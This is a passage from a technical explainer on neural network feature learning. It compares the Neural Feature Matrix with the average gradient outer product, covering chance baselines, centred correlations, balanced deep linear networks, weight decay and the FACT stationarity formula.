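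### The baseline for unrelated matrices

A cosine similarity of 0.5 sounds like a halfway point between no agreement and full agreement. For the NFM and the AGOP it need not be, because neither matrix can have a negative eigenvalue. Mathematicians call such symmetric matrices positive semidefinite. Let A have eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors uᵢ of length 1, and let B have eigenvalues μⱼ with eigenvectors vⱼ. The inner product of the two matrices, taken entry by entry, is

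tr(AB) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

No term in this sum is negative, so the cosine cannot be negative. *Emergence in non-neural models* gives its value under exact proportionality as ±1, but −1 is impossible. The cosine is zero only if every eigenvector of A with a non-zero eigenvalue is orthogonal to every such eigenvector of B.

Unrelated matrices therefore have a positive cosine on average. If the eigenvectors of B point in random directions in m dimensions, the average of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is 1/m. Let r(A) = tr(A)²/‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is an effective number of directions, and it equals k for a matrix with k equal non-zero eigenvalues. The average cosine is then

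√(r(A) r(B)) / m.

For two matrices with five effective directions each, this chance level is 0.17 if m = 29 and 0.005 if m = 1,024. For two matrices that spread evenly over all directions, it is 1. The chance level therefore depends on matrix size, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to this the higher control values in the first layer on the tabular tasks, where the matrices were smallest. A correlation of 0.85 is still far above chance if both matrices concentrate on a few directions.

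However, the two matrices are never unrelated, because they share the weights. By the chain rule,

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average gradient outer product with respect to the values that the layer computes just before applying φ. If K is the identity matrix, the AGOP equals the NFM for any W. At the other extreme, if W responds to only one input direction, both matrices consist of that direction alone and are proportional for any K. A correlation near 1 in a layer that has narrowed to a single direction says little more than that the layer has narrowed.

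Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala therefore used a more demanding control. They trained a fully connected network on the earlier target with five coordinates in a ring and obtained a cosine of 0.93. K was far from the identity matrix, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the cosine fell to 0.53, so alignment between W and K accounted for less than half of the original cosine. The same test on CelebA also lowered the correlation.

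The weaker results are hard to judge because the right baseline differs from layer to layer. The value of 0.595 in the last hidden layer for SVHN could reflect considerable alignment or almost none. Comparing a trained NFM with its starting value does not show which, because the starting matrix does not share the trained weights. Another demanding test compares the AGOP with a rival formula for the NFM, as Boix-Adsera and colleagues did on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

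### Choices that change the correlation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not compute the trained NFM from the trained weights as they stood. They subtracted the initial weights W₀ and used

(W − W₀)ᵀ(W − W₀),

while taking the AGOP from the complete trained network. In a wide layer this can make a large difference. Suppose the NFM starts as the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, training adds 10 in one direction, and the AGOP lies entirely in that direction. The cosine with the full NFM is only 0.33, because the 1,023 other directions still have eigenvalue 1. If the added part comes entirely from the weight changes, subtraction raises the cosine to 1.

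Subtraction is a reasonable way to isolate what a layer has learned, but it tests a different claim from the original ansatz, which concerns the complete weights. In the example, the trained layer still passes on all the directions that do not affect the output.

Starting a layer near zero largely removes the difference, since there is then little to subtract. Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew the first-layer weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴ in the main tabular experiment and 10⁻⁶ for the image networks, to reduce the influence of the initial weights on the correlation. The high first-layer values in the table therefore come from favourable conditions, although correlations were also high in ImageNet networks that nobody trained for this purpose.

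Small initial weights also change what the network learns. In a ReLU network without normalisation, shrinking the initial weights has the same effect as enlarging the labels, so the weights have to move further to fit the data. On the ring task, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala found that smaller initial weights produced a higher correlation and an NFM that better matched the structure of the target. With large initial weights, the NFM stayed close to the identity matrix and the relevant coordinates showed only faintly in the AGOP. They caution that a network with a smooth φ and very small initial weights starts out almost linear and may have difficulty representing complicated functions.

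The choice between Pearson correlation and cosine similarity matters most for small matrices and for matrices whose entries mostly share a sign. The two measures differed widely for the identity matrix in the earlier three-dimensional example, but both are 0.03 if irrelevant coordinates bring the total to 1,000, because the mean entry that Pearson correlation subtracts is then close to zero. Pearson correlation can also be negative even when cosine similarity is not. Two 2 × 2 matrices, one with a 1 in the upper left corner and the other with a 1 in the lower right, and zeros elsewhere, have a cosine similarity of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −0.33.

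Finally, the choice of exponent affects the measured correlation. The 2022 and 2023 experiments compared the NFM with the AGOP, not its square root. In the earlier example, the AGOP has eigenvalues 100 and 1. If the NFM has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 1, taking the square root of the AGOP makes the match exact, but the cosine is already 0.996 without it because the largest eigenvalues dominate. If a hundred directions have eigenvalue 1, the square root raises the cosine from 0.77 to 1. It also makes the AGOP less concentrated in one direction, which raises the cosine expected for randomly oriented matrices from 0.15 to 0.60. A higher correlation after a change of exponent is therefore partly due to the higher baseline.

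## How gradient descent produces the alignment

The factorisation AGOP = WᵀKW, which appeared above as a reason for caution about baselines, is also the starting point for explaining the ansatz. Let x be the input to a layer, z = Wx the values that the layer computes before applying φ, and g the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. A small shift v in x moves z by Wv and the output by g · Wv, so the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. Averaging the outer products over n examples gives

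AGOP = (1/n) Σₚ Wᵀgₚgₚᵀ W = WᵀKW, with K = (1/n) Σₚ gₚgₚᵀ.

K has one row and one column per neuron. The output is most sensitive to changes across the neurons along the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues.

### Alignment between W and K

Any weight matrix is a sum of the form

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input, the uᵢ are perpendicular patterns across the neurons, and each σᵢ is a positive strength. The layer responds to vᵢ with the pattern uᵢ. In these terms,

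NFM = Σᵢ σᵢ² vᵢvᵢᵀ

AGOP = Σᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ (uᵢᵀKuⱼ) vᵢvⱼᵀ.

The NFM and the AGOP are exactly proportional if uᵢᵀKuⱼ is zero when i ≠ j and has the same positive value for every i = j. This means that the output is equally sensitive to every pattern the layer can produce. The version with exponent 1/2 holds if K is proportional to WWᵀ, because the AGOP is then proportional to the square of the NFM. In that case, the output is most sensitive to the patterns that the layer produces most strongly.

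A cosine close to 1 requires less than either condition. Suppose W has strengths 3 and 1, so the NFM has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and K has eigenvalues 100 and 1. If K's larger eigenvalue belongs to the layer's stronger pattern, the AGOP has eigenvalues 900 and 1, and the cosine is 0.99. If it belongs to the weaker pattern, the AGOP has eigenvalues 9 and 100, and the cosine is 0.20. So when K's eigenvalues are very uneven, the correlation depends on how K's eigenvectors line up with the patterns uᵢ.

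The random-eigenvector control on the ring task measures this dependence. It lowered the cosine from 0.93 to 0.53, and what remains comes from the weights that both matrices share. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala found a larger drop in a network that detects glasses in CelebA photographs. They compared only the diagonals of the two matrices, which hold one weight per pixel, and the Pearson correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.04 without the alignment. The drop may be larger partly because they used Pearson correlation instead of cosine.

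### Separating the change from the initial weights

Training changes W and K together, so the alignment could come from either. To test whether K moves towards W, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala kept W at its initial value and used only the change in the gradients g. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on normally distributed inputs, the correlation computed this way fell during training. A term that combined the changes in W and g contributed little at first but became relevant later. They therefore looked at how W moves to explain the alignment.

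Let W₀ be the initial weights and ΔW = W − W₀ the change. Then

NFM = ΔWᵀΔW + W₀ᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW₀ + W₀ᵀW₀,

and the AGOP has the same four terms with K between the factors. The centred correlation is the cosine similarity between ΔWᵀΔW and ΔWᵀKΔW, with K taken from the current network. It differs from the measure in the 2022 preprint, where Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from the NFM but not from the AGOP.

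Before training, ΔW is zero, so the centred correlation is undefined. The theory concerns its value as soon as the weights begin to move.

### The first gradient step

For squared error, the calculation has four steps:

1. Raising the weight from input j to neuron i changes the output at the rate gᵢxⱼ. The gradient of the output with respect to the whole matrix W is therefore gxᵀ.
2. Let rₚ be the label of example p minus the network's output. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by ΔW = η Σₚ rₚ gₚ x⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ.
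3. Every column of ΔW is thus a combination of the vectors gₚ, and K is the average outer product of the same vectors. A pattern that many examples share is strong in K, and it is also strong in ΔW unless the examples' contributions cancel.
4. Let S be the n × n matrix whose entry for examples p and q is gₚ · g_q. Multiplying out gives

ΔWᵀΔW = η² Σₚ Σ_q rₚ r_q Sₚ_q x⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽q⁾ᵀ

ΔWᵀKΔW = (η²/n) Σₚ Σ_q rₚ r_q (S²)ₚ_q x⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽q⁾ᵀ.

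Apart from the constant, the two expressions differ only in that the second has S² where the first has S. S and S² have the same eigenvectors, so the results are often similar. If all the non-zero eigenvalues of S are equal, S² is a multiple of S and the centred correlation is exactly 1. The correlation can be lower when the eigenvalues are very unequal, because S² gives more weight to the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

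Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala call S the pre-activation tangent kernel. They derive these formulas for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and expect them to apply at small and intermediate step sizes too. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces rₚ.

The derivation does not assume that the labels follow any rule, so even with random labels, the first gradient step would build ΔW from the vectors that make up K. A high centred correlation early in training is therefore no evidence that a network has found useful features.

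### Earlier proofs from zero initial weights

The proofs in the 2022 preprint fit into this picture as extreme cases. Four of them start the trained first layer at zero, which removes W₀ from the comparison:

| Network | Trained weights | Examples | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation and depth | First layer | 1 | Any number |
| Any activation and depth | First layer | Any number | 1 |
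| Two layers, no φ, infinitely wide | First layer | Any number | Any number |
| Two layers, no φ, infinitely wide | Both layers | Any number | 2 |

With a single example x, every gradient step adds a multiple of xᵀ to each row of W. The weights therefore always have the form uxᵀ, so both the NFM and the AGOP are multiples of xxᵀ. With many examples, z starts at zero for every input, so all the gₚ equal the same vector g. A single step then gives W = ηg(Σₚ yₚx⁽ᵖ⁾)ᵀ, where yₚ is the label. In the two networks without φ, every step changes W along one fixed pattern, which the random output weights determine.

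In all four cases, W responds to only one input direction, so the two matrices are proportional for any K, as noted earlier. These proofs establish the ansatz where it does not require W and K to align, and they do not cover layers that learn several directions.

Another theorem in the preprint allows any number of directions but does not involve training the layer. It applies to a deep ReLU network with an arbitrary, fixed first layer W₁ and random weights in all later layers. If the later layers are infinitely wide, the AGOP averaged over standard normal inputs and the random output weights equals W₁ᵀW₁ divided by the number of first-layer neurons. Because the random later layers treat all neurons alike and independently, the average K is a multiple of the identity matrix. The proof also uses gradient independence, a common simplification that replaces the weights in a gradient calculation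 with fresh random copies.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues apply the theorem layer by layer, training one layer and freezing it before moving to the next. But the identity holds for any W₁, including an untrained one, so it cannot explain how training changes the features. In an ordinary network, the later layers adapt to the first during training, and K is far from a multiple of the identity matrix.

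### High-dimensional inputs

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala prove a result for random initial weights that do not have to be zero. Under the following conditions, the centred correlation at the first instant of training tends to 1:

- The inputs come from the uniform distribution on a sphere in d dimensions, and d tends to infinity.
- The number of examples grows faster than d times a certain power of log d, but more slowly than d^(2−δ) for some δ > 0.
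- The network has a single hidden layer of infinite width, with normally distributed initial weights, and training minimises squared error.
- The network's output is zero at the start, either because the initial weights are tiny or because one subtracts the output of an untrained copy.
- The entries of S depend on the inner product of two inputs through a function with two derivatives everywhere, which excludes ReLU.
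- The labels grow no faster than a power of log d, and the target has a linear part, meaning that the average of f(x)x does not shrink to zero.

Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular, so the entries of S for pairs of different examples are all close to one constant. The constant part of S has equal entries, and therefore a single non-zero eigenvalue. It dominates both expressions from the first gradient step, so each is approximately a multiple of bbᵀ, where b = Σₚ yₚx⁽ᵖ⁾. The target's linear part makes b large enough for this term to outweigh the rest.

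Although the theorem assumes random initial weights, it resembles the 2022 proofs in that the initial change in W points almost entirely along one input direction, the one in which the target has a linear trend. The theorem does not cover the ring task, because its target is a sum of products of two coordinates, which has no linear part. High centred correlations on such targets need a further explanation, such as a favourable spectrum of S.

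The theorem assumes infinite width, but it covers ways of scaling the initial weights under which very wide networks learn features, as well as those under which they behave like fixed kernel machines.

### Dependence on the data

If the spectrum of S matters, some data should produce a low centred correlation. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala worked this out for a network with one hidden layer and the squaring function as φ. Define

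M = Σₚ yₚ x⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ and C = Σₚ x⁽ᵖ⁾x⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ.

C describes how the inputs vary, and M does the same with each example weighted by its label. Early in training, ΔWᵀΔW averaged over the initial weights is proportional to M², while ΔWᵀKΔW averaged the same way is a combination of M² and MCM. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity and the two averages are proportional to each other. They can differ by more than a scale factor if C is small in the directions where M is large.

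They used random matrix theory to predict the correlation itself, not only these averages, when the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width grow in proportion. They assumed that a single large network behaves like the average over many such networks, and that its initial weights are independent of the data in a sense suited to matrices.

They then constructed a data set to break the alignment, with 1,024 examples of 1,024 inputs each, and used a network with 1,024 neurons. A fraction of the examples has label 1 and varies mostly along a single direction. The second group has labels close to zero and varies least where the first group varies most. The network's output is zero at the start, so the second group has almost no error and hardly changes the weights, but it still counts in the average that defines K. Enlarging the second group therefore changes ΔWᵀKΔW while ΔWᵀΔW keeps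 the structure that the first group gives it. The centred correlation fell as the second group grew, and the measured values closely followed the prediction for each of four random versions of the data.

Such a data set is unlikely to occur by accident, but less contrived data can also lower the correlation. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala studied networks with two hidden layers and varied how quickly the variance of normally distributed inputs falls from one direction to the next. The centred correlation was lower at intermediate rates than at the extremes, where the non-zero variances are nearly equal or a few directions dominate. A simplified prediction that replaces K with its average over initial weights reproduced this pattern well for the squaring function and less well for ReLU.

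### Centred and ordinary correlations during training

The theory covers only the start of training, so the remaining evidence comes from experiments on the networks with large initial weights described earlier: fully connected ones with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, a VGG-11 without batch normalisation, and a GPT-type model with three attention layers. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala found that the centred correlation was close to 1 early in training, while the ordinary correlation started lower and rose to match it in most settings.

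The four-term expansion implies this when ΔW grows larger than W₀. In the earlier example with the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, adding 100 instead of 10 in the AGOP's direction raises the cosine from 0.33 to 0.95. Measurements of ‖ΔW‖ relative to ‖W‖ confirmed that the weights moved far from their initial values. In separate experiments on normally distributed inputs, the size of the initial weights affected the ordinary correlation much more than the centred one.

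The GPT-type model extends the evidence beyond the theory. It was trained with Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight, so ΔW is no longer a simple sum of terms gₚx⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ. The centred correlation was still higher than the uncentred one. The model was also trained without weight decay, so the relation can begin to form without it.

The timing suggests that changes in the weights produce the ansatz, but late in training the two correlations share most of their terms, so they must agree. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala ran a stronger test by intervening with Speed Limited Optimization, a training rule that forces the weights of a chosen layer to change.

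Their calculation also uses the gradients gₚ from the untrained network. As training continues, these gradients change with W, and earlier contributions to ΔW reflect outdated values of K. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala acknowledge that predicting the correlation later in training will probably require a theory of how K changes. One can avoid this problem by studying only the conditions that hold when training stops.

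### Learning the target's directions before the loss falls

Agreement between the NFM and the AGOP is useful only if the AGOP reflects the target. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) proves that it can do so very early in training, while the loss has hardly changed. The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and small random initial weights. All parameters train together by gradient descent on the exact average loss over normally distributed inputs. The target is a sum of functions of r perpendicular directions, each either a cubic such as t³ − 3t or a related damped curve.

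Kumar measures how well the r leading eigenvectors of the AGOP align with the target's r directions, using the squared cosine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. This score is high only if every target direction lies close to the span of the eigenvectors. With high probability, the score rises from at most 0.25 to at least 0.75 while the loss stays close to its initial value of about 1. The loss falls later in the same run.

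As in the kernel result of Zhu and colleagues, a network that predicts badly can have an informative AGOP. Its output can be tiny and still vary in the right directions. If the output were 1% of the target at every input, the squared error would be 0.98 of its starting value, but the AGOP would be the target's EGOP multiplied by 0.0001, with the same eigenvectors. The hidden neurons also improve as predictors during the plateau. Refitting only the output weights, under a fixed limit on their size, gives an error more than 0.399 lower than the same refit at the start.

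Simulations showed the same behaviour for targets outside the theorem. One was the product of x₂ and a smooth version of ReLU applied to x₁. Over fifty random starts, the average alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near 1. The refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455. Kumar proves a similar result for SwiGLU networks, but only for the leading eigenvector. These networks multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a smooth activation.

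The cubic targets in Kumar's theorem have no linear part, so the high-dimensional theorem of Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala does not cover them. But Kumar relates the AGOP to the target, while the other theorem relates it to the NFM. Kumar neither assumes nor proves that the AGOP is proportional to the NFM. Kumar's guarantees also require exact averages over the input distribution, and the initial weights may have to be exponentially small. The guarantees do not bound how many examples a real network would need.

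## Deep linear networks and conditions at the end of training

The difficulty with following training step by step is that K changes along with W. In networks without nonlinearities, one can work out exactly how the two change together. A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn,

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x.

A deep linear network can only represent linear functions, whatever its depth, but its layers still influence one another during training, so theorists often use it as a test case. Its Jacobian is the product J = W_L … W₁ at every input, so the AGOP is JᵀJ regardless of which data points one averages over.

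### Balanced layers and the exponent 1/L

Two adjacent layers have balanced weights if

WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁.

Both sides have one row and one column for each neuron between the two layers. The left side measures how strongly layer l produces each pattern across those neurons, and the right side measures how strongly layer l + 1 amplifies it. In a two-layer linear network, the right side is also the first layer's K, so balance means K equals WWᵀ, which is the condition for the ansatz with exponent 1/2.

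Gradient flow preserves balance, as Arora, Cohen and Hazan showed in 2018. For two layers, let G hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of the product W₂W₁. By the chain rule,

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

Multiplying out shows that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂). Their difference therefore stays constant during training, so it remains zero if it starts at zero.

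Tansley and colleagues use this to derive the ansatz for any number of layers. With three layers, the calculation is:

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁

= W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₂W₂ᵀ)W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁

= W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³.

Each further layer raises the power by one, so for L layers

NFM = AGOP^(1/L).

This is an equality, with no unknown constant, and it holds at every moment of training, whether or not the network fits the data. The two-layer case, with exponent 1/2, comes from the *Science* paper. Boix-Adsera and colleagues credit the scaling with depth to the 2024 work of Radhakrishnan and colleagues on low-rank matrices. That work also proves that one can reproduce the solutions favoured by deep linear networks by training only the last layer and setting the others from suitable powers of the AGOP, without backpropagation.

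The result implies that the exponent differs between layers. There are L − l + 1 layers from layer l to the output, so the same argument gives layer l the exponent 1/(L − l + 1). In a five-layer network, the exponents run from 1/5 in the first layer to 1 in the last, where the NFM and the AGOP are equal by definition.

Any positive exponent also fits a linear network with a single output, because W_L then has only one row and balance forces every other layer to have rank one.

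### Reading a high cosine

Take two layers that both equal diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They are balanced, since both sides of the condition equal diag(4, 1). The product of the layers is also diag(4, 1), so

NFM = diag(4, 1) and AGOP = diag(16, 1).

The square root of the AGOP is diag(4, 1), an exact match. But other exponents also score well:

| Power of the AGOP | Resulting matrix | Cosine with the NFM |
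|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(1, 1) | 0.857 |
| 1/3 | diag(2.52, 1) | 0.991 |
| 1/2 | diag(4, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | diag(16, 1) | 0.983 |
| 2 | diag(256, 1) | 0.971 |

With exponent 1, the AGOP overstates the ratio of the eigenvalues by a factor of four, but the cosine is still 0.983. Keeping only the leading eigenvector gives a cosine of 0.970, and the identity matrix, which contains no information about the network, gives 0.857. A cosine of 0.98 is therefore evidence that the leading directions agree, but only weak evidence about the exponent or the weaker directions. To estimate the exponent, one would compare the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which gives weak and strong directions equal weight.

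The NFM and the AGOP can agree about directions but weight them very differently. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports an example in ReLU networks whose targets depend on 6 to 12 input directions. The leading AGOP eigenvectors lay close to those directions, with an average squared cosine between 0.85 and 0.96, and the subspace spanned by the target's directions held 83% to 90% of the sum of the AGOP's eigenvalues. But that subspace held only 29% to 50% of the squared size of the weights. If the NFM were proportional to the AGOP, these two shares would be equal.

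This rules out exponent 1 for those networks, but not smaller exponents, which the experiment did not test. Suppose that 8 of 100 directions are relevant and equally share 87% of the sum of the AGOP's eigenvalues, while the other 92 equally share the remaining 13%. Taking the square root of the AGOP (exponent 1/2) lowers the relevant directions' share to 43%, well within the range found for the weights.

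### Unbalanced layers and weight decay

Ordinary random initial weights are not balanced, and gradient flow preserves the imbalance. The layers W₁ = diag(1, 2) and W₂ = diag(4, 1/2) also have the product diag(4, 1), so the AGOP is the same as before. But the NFM is diag(1, 4), whose cosine with the square root of the AGOP is 0.47. Continued training would not correct this mismatch. Very small initial weights avoid most of the problem, because the difference between the two sides of the balance condition starts tiny and stays tiny while the weights grow.

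Weight decay removes the imbalance whatever its initial size. It adds −λW to the rate of change of every weight matrix, where λ is its strength, so W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ each shrink at an additional rate of 2λ times their current value. The terms from the loss still cancel in the difference, which leaves

imbalance at time t = e^(−2λt) × initial imbalance.

Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between the AGOP and the L-th power of the NFM also shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−2λt). Their bound on the gap between the NFM and AGOP^(1/L) shrinks like e^(−2λt/L), which is slower for deeper networks. With λ = 0.01, this bound takes about 230 units of time to shrink tenfold for two layers and 576 for five.

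The theorem limits the absolute size of the gap, not the cosine. Strong weight decay can make the gap vanish by shrinking all the weights to zero, even if the network has learned nothing. In practice, when Tansley and colleagues used targets built from bell-shaped functions, λ = 0.01 drove the weights towards zero and the networks did not learn the target.

### Tests with ordinary optimizers

The theorems assume gradient flow, so Tansley and colleagues tested whether the result still holds under gradient descent with finite steps, Adam, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They also tested momentum, which adds a running average of earlier steps to each new one.

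The test networks had two to five linear layers of width 64, followed by a single ReLU layer so that they could fit nonlinear targets. The targets depended on 2, 5 or 20 directions of a 20-dimensional input, and the training set had 2,048 points. The AGOP is that of the linear part alone, which has 64 outputs, so the tests concern the theorem about linear layers and do not measure how the complete network's output responds to its input.

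With balanced initial weights and SGD, the cosine was highest at the predicted exponent 1/L, with or without weight decay of any strength they tried. From ordinary initial weights, the same exponent came out best only if the weight decay was strong enough. For targets with five relevant directions, the cosines between the NFM and AGOP^(1/L) after training were:

| Linear layers | Weight decay | Gradient descent | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
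|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10⁻² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values near 0.95 are less impressive than they look, because the cosine in a five-layer example was already 0.915 before training. Raising an AGOP to the power 1/5 brings its eigenvalues so close together that the result almost always resembles the identity matrix. The NFM of random weights also resembles the identity.

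The formula for the imbalance explains much of the table. SGD took about 1.9 million steps with a step size of 10⁻⁴, or t = 192. By then, weight decay of 10⁻² should have removed 98% of the initial imbalance, but weight decay of 10⁻³ only about a third. Momentum, at the setting used, makes steps in a consistent direction about ten times as large, so the weaker decay should then also have removed 98%. Consistent with this, the cosine for 10⁻³ rises from 0.98 to 1.00 with momentum. Tansley and colleagues found that momentum sped up the alignment for both SGD and gradient descent, and that deeper networks aligned more slowly.

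Other results fit gradient flow less well. When the target depended on all 20 directions, five-layer networks trained by SGD with momentum reached a cosine of only 0.93 at the strongest weight decay and 0.83 at the weakest, which is below the starting value in the example above. Label noise also lowered the cosine. For targets with two relevant directions and weight decay of 10⁻³, it fell from 1.00 to 0.94 in five-layer networks trained the same way. A likely reason is that noisy steps keep creating imbalance, which the theory leaves out.

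Networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits also aligned, and they did so faster with Adam than with SGD with momentum. In separate experiments, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained linear networks of several depths with a weight decay of 10⁻². All the layers reached the same strengths, and the cosine similarity between AGOP^(1/L) and the NFM was close to 1.

### What remains with nonlinear layers

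A nonlinearity between two layers breaks the derivation, because the loss no longer depends on their weight matrices only through the product. In ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient flow still preserves, for each hidden neuron, the difference between the squared length of its incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. These differences are only the diagonal entries of WₗWₗᵀ − Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁, and the proof needs the whole matrix to be preserved.

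Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore studies a weaker condition, which requires the NFM and the AGOP to share eigenvectors but allows any relation between their eigenvalues. Two symmetric matrices A and B share a full set of eigenvectors exactly when their commutator, AB − BA, is zero. In the example with diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1), the commutator is zero, so we can tell that the eigenvectors match before choosing an exponent.

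However, this condition also holds for the earlier three-neuron network, whose NFM and AGOP have the same eigenvectors but in a different order by eigenvalue. The commutator can therefore be zero even when a layer amplifies the wrong directions, so one also has to check the order of the eigenvalues.

The commutator has a useful expression in terms of W and K:

AGOP · NFM − NFM · AGOP = Wᵀ(K · WWᵀ − WWᵀ · K)W.

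The outer factors W suppress patterns that the layer produces weakly, so the two matrices can appear well aligned even though K and WWᵀ differ on those patterns. Nyström also traces the mismatch between K and WWᵀ to several sources, including the activation function and imbalance between adjacent layers. These sources largely cancelled each other in the inner layers of deeper networks. The training error fell about a thousandfold in these experiments, but the mismatch due to the activation function did not fall with it. This is evidence against the idea that nonlinear layers become compatible simply because the network fits the data.

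### The zero-gradient condition

If training uses weight decay and comes to rest, one can obtain an exact formula for the NFM of a nonlinear layer without following its history. Consider a layer with input h and output z = Wh, before φ. For each example, define

a = −∇ₕℓ and b = −∇_zℓ,

where ℓ is the loss on that example. These are the directions in which one would shift the layer's input or output to lower the loss fastest. By the chain rule, a = Wᵀb.

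Training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At a stationary point the gradient of this total is zero:

λW − (1/n) Σₚ bₚhₚᵀ = 0.

Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left and rearranging gives

WᵀW = (1/nλ) Σₚ aₚhₚᵀ.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues named this formula the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT) and use the same name for the matrix on its right-hand side. It had already appeared as a lemma in the appendix of *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024). The formula applies to any weight matrix that enters the model through multiplication, including those in convolutional and attention layers, and does not assume a particular activation function or loss.

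For a direction v of length 1, the formula becomes

‖Wv‖² = (1/nλ) Σₚ (aₚ · v)(hₚ · v).

The factor hₚ · v is the amount of v present in the layer's input, and aₚ · v is how much the loss would fall per unit of additional v. A direction contributes only if it is present in some of the layer's inputs and strengthening it on those inputs would still lower the loss. When the weights stop changing, this remaining benefit exactly offsets the weight decay penalty. The factor 1/λ appears because weaker decay lets the weights grow until less benefit remains.

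Suppose the two layers are both diag(2, 1), the inputs satisfy (1/n) Σₚ xₚxₚᵀ = I, the loss is half the squared error, and the target is diag(4 + λ, 1 + λ)x. The network computes diag(4, 1)x, so its error is λx, and the layers are at a stationary point. Here a = λ · diag(4, 1)x, and FACT equals diag(4, 1), which is the NFM without any exponent. The AGOP is diag(16, 1) because it multiplies the Jacobian by itself, so it needs a square root to match the NFM. FACT contains the Jacobian only once, and the remaining errors provide any correction needed for depth.

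### FACT in trained networks

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with squared error and weight decay of 10⁻⁴, stopping when the training loss on a batch was 0.001 or less. Averaged over five runs, FACT's Pearson correlation with the NFM was high in all layers and generally higher than the AGOP's. They state no exponent for the AGOP in this comparison, and a well-chosen one might narrow the gap. In the deep linear networks, FACT had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the NFM at every depth, and AGOP^(1/L) had a cosine close to 1.

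A high correlation with the NFM means something different for FACT than for the AGOP. FACT must match the NFM at any stationary point, even for a network that has memorised random labels, so a high correlation mostly confirms that training has reached such a point. The AGOP isn't guaranteed to match the NFM, and its formula doesn't use the labels, the errors or λ. FACT also explains less than its form may suggest, because a and h both depend on the trained weights. It gives a condition that the final weights satisfy, but many other sets of weights can satisfy it too.

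FACT describes the weights poorly before the end of training. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the NFM stayed low for most epochs and then rose sharply to almost 1. Away from a stationary point, the FACT matrix need not be symmetric. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that a symmetric version, the square root of the product of FACT and its transpose, had some correlation with the NFM earlier in training. They describe FACT's failure to hold during this period as a limitation for studying how features develop, since that is when features form.

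The formula also requires weight decay. If λ is zero, the stationary condition only requires the average of ahᵀ to be zero, which leaves the NFM undetermined. Boix-Adsera and colleagues consider weight decay a reasonable assumption because developers often use a fairly large amount when pretraining language models. The weights also have to reach a stationary point. When both conditions are met, FACT holds even on data constructed to make the ansatz fail.

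### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin and colleagues ask whether the end of training imposes more relations than this one. For a layer with input h and output z, they compare three matrices on each side:

| Quantity | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | average of hhᵀ | average of zzᵀ |
| Loss gradients | average of aaᵀ | average of bbᵀ |
| Weights | WᵀW | WWᵀ |

The canonical representation hypothesis is that training makes the three matrices in each column proportional to one another. Each of the two columns contains three pairs, so there are six relations in all. If this holds, a layer's input would vary most in the directions that most affect the loss, and not at all in directions that don't affect it.

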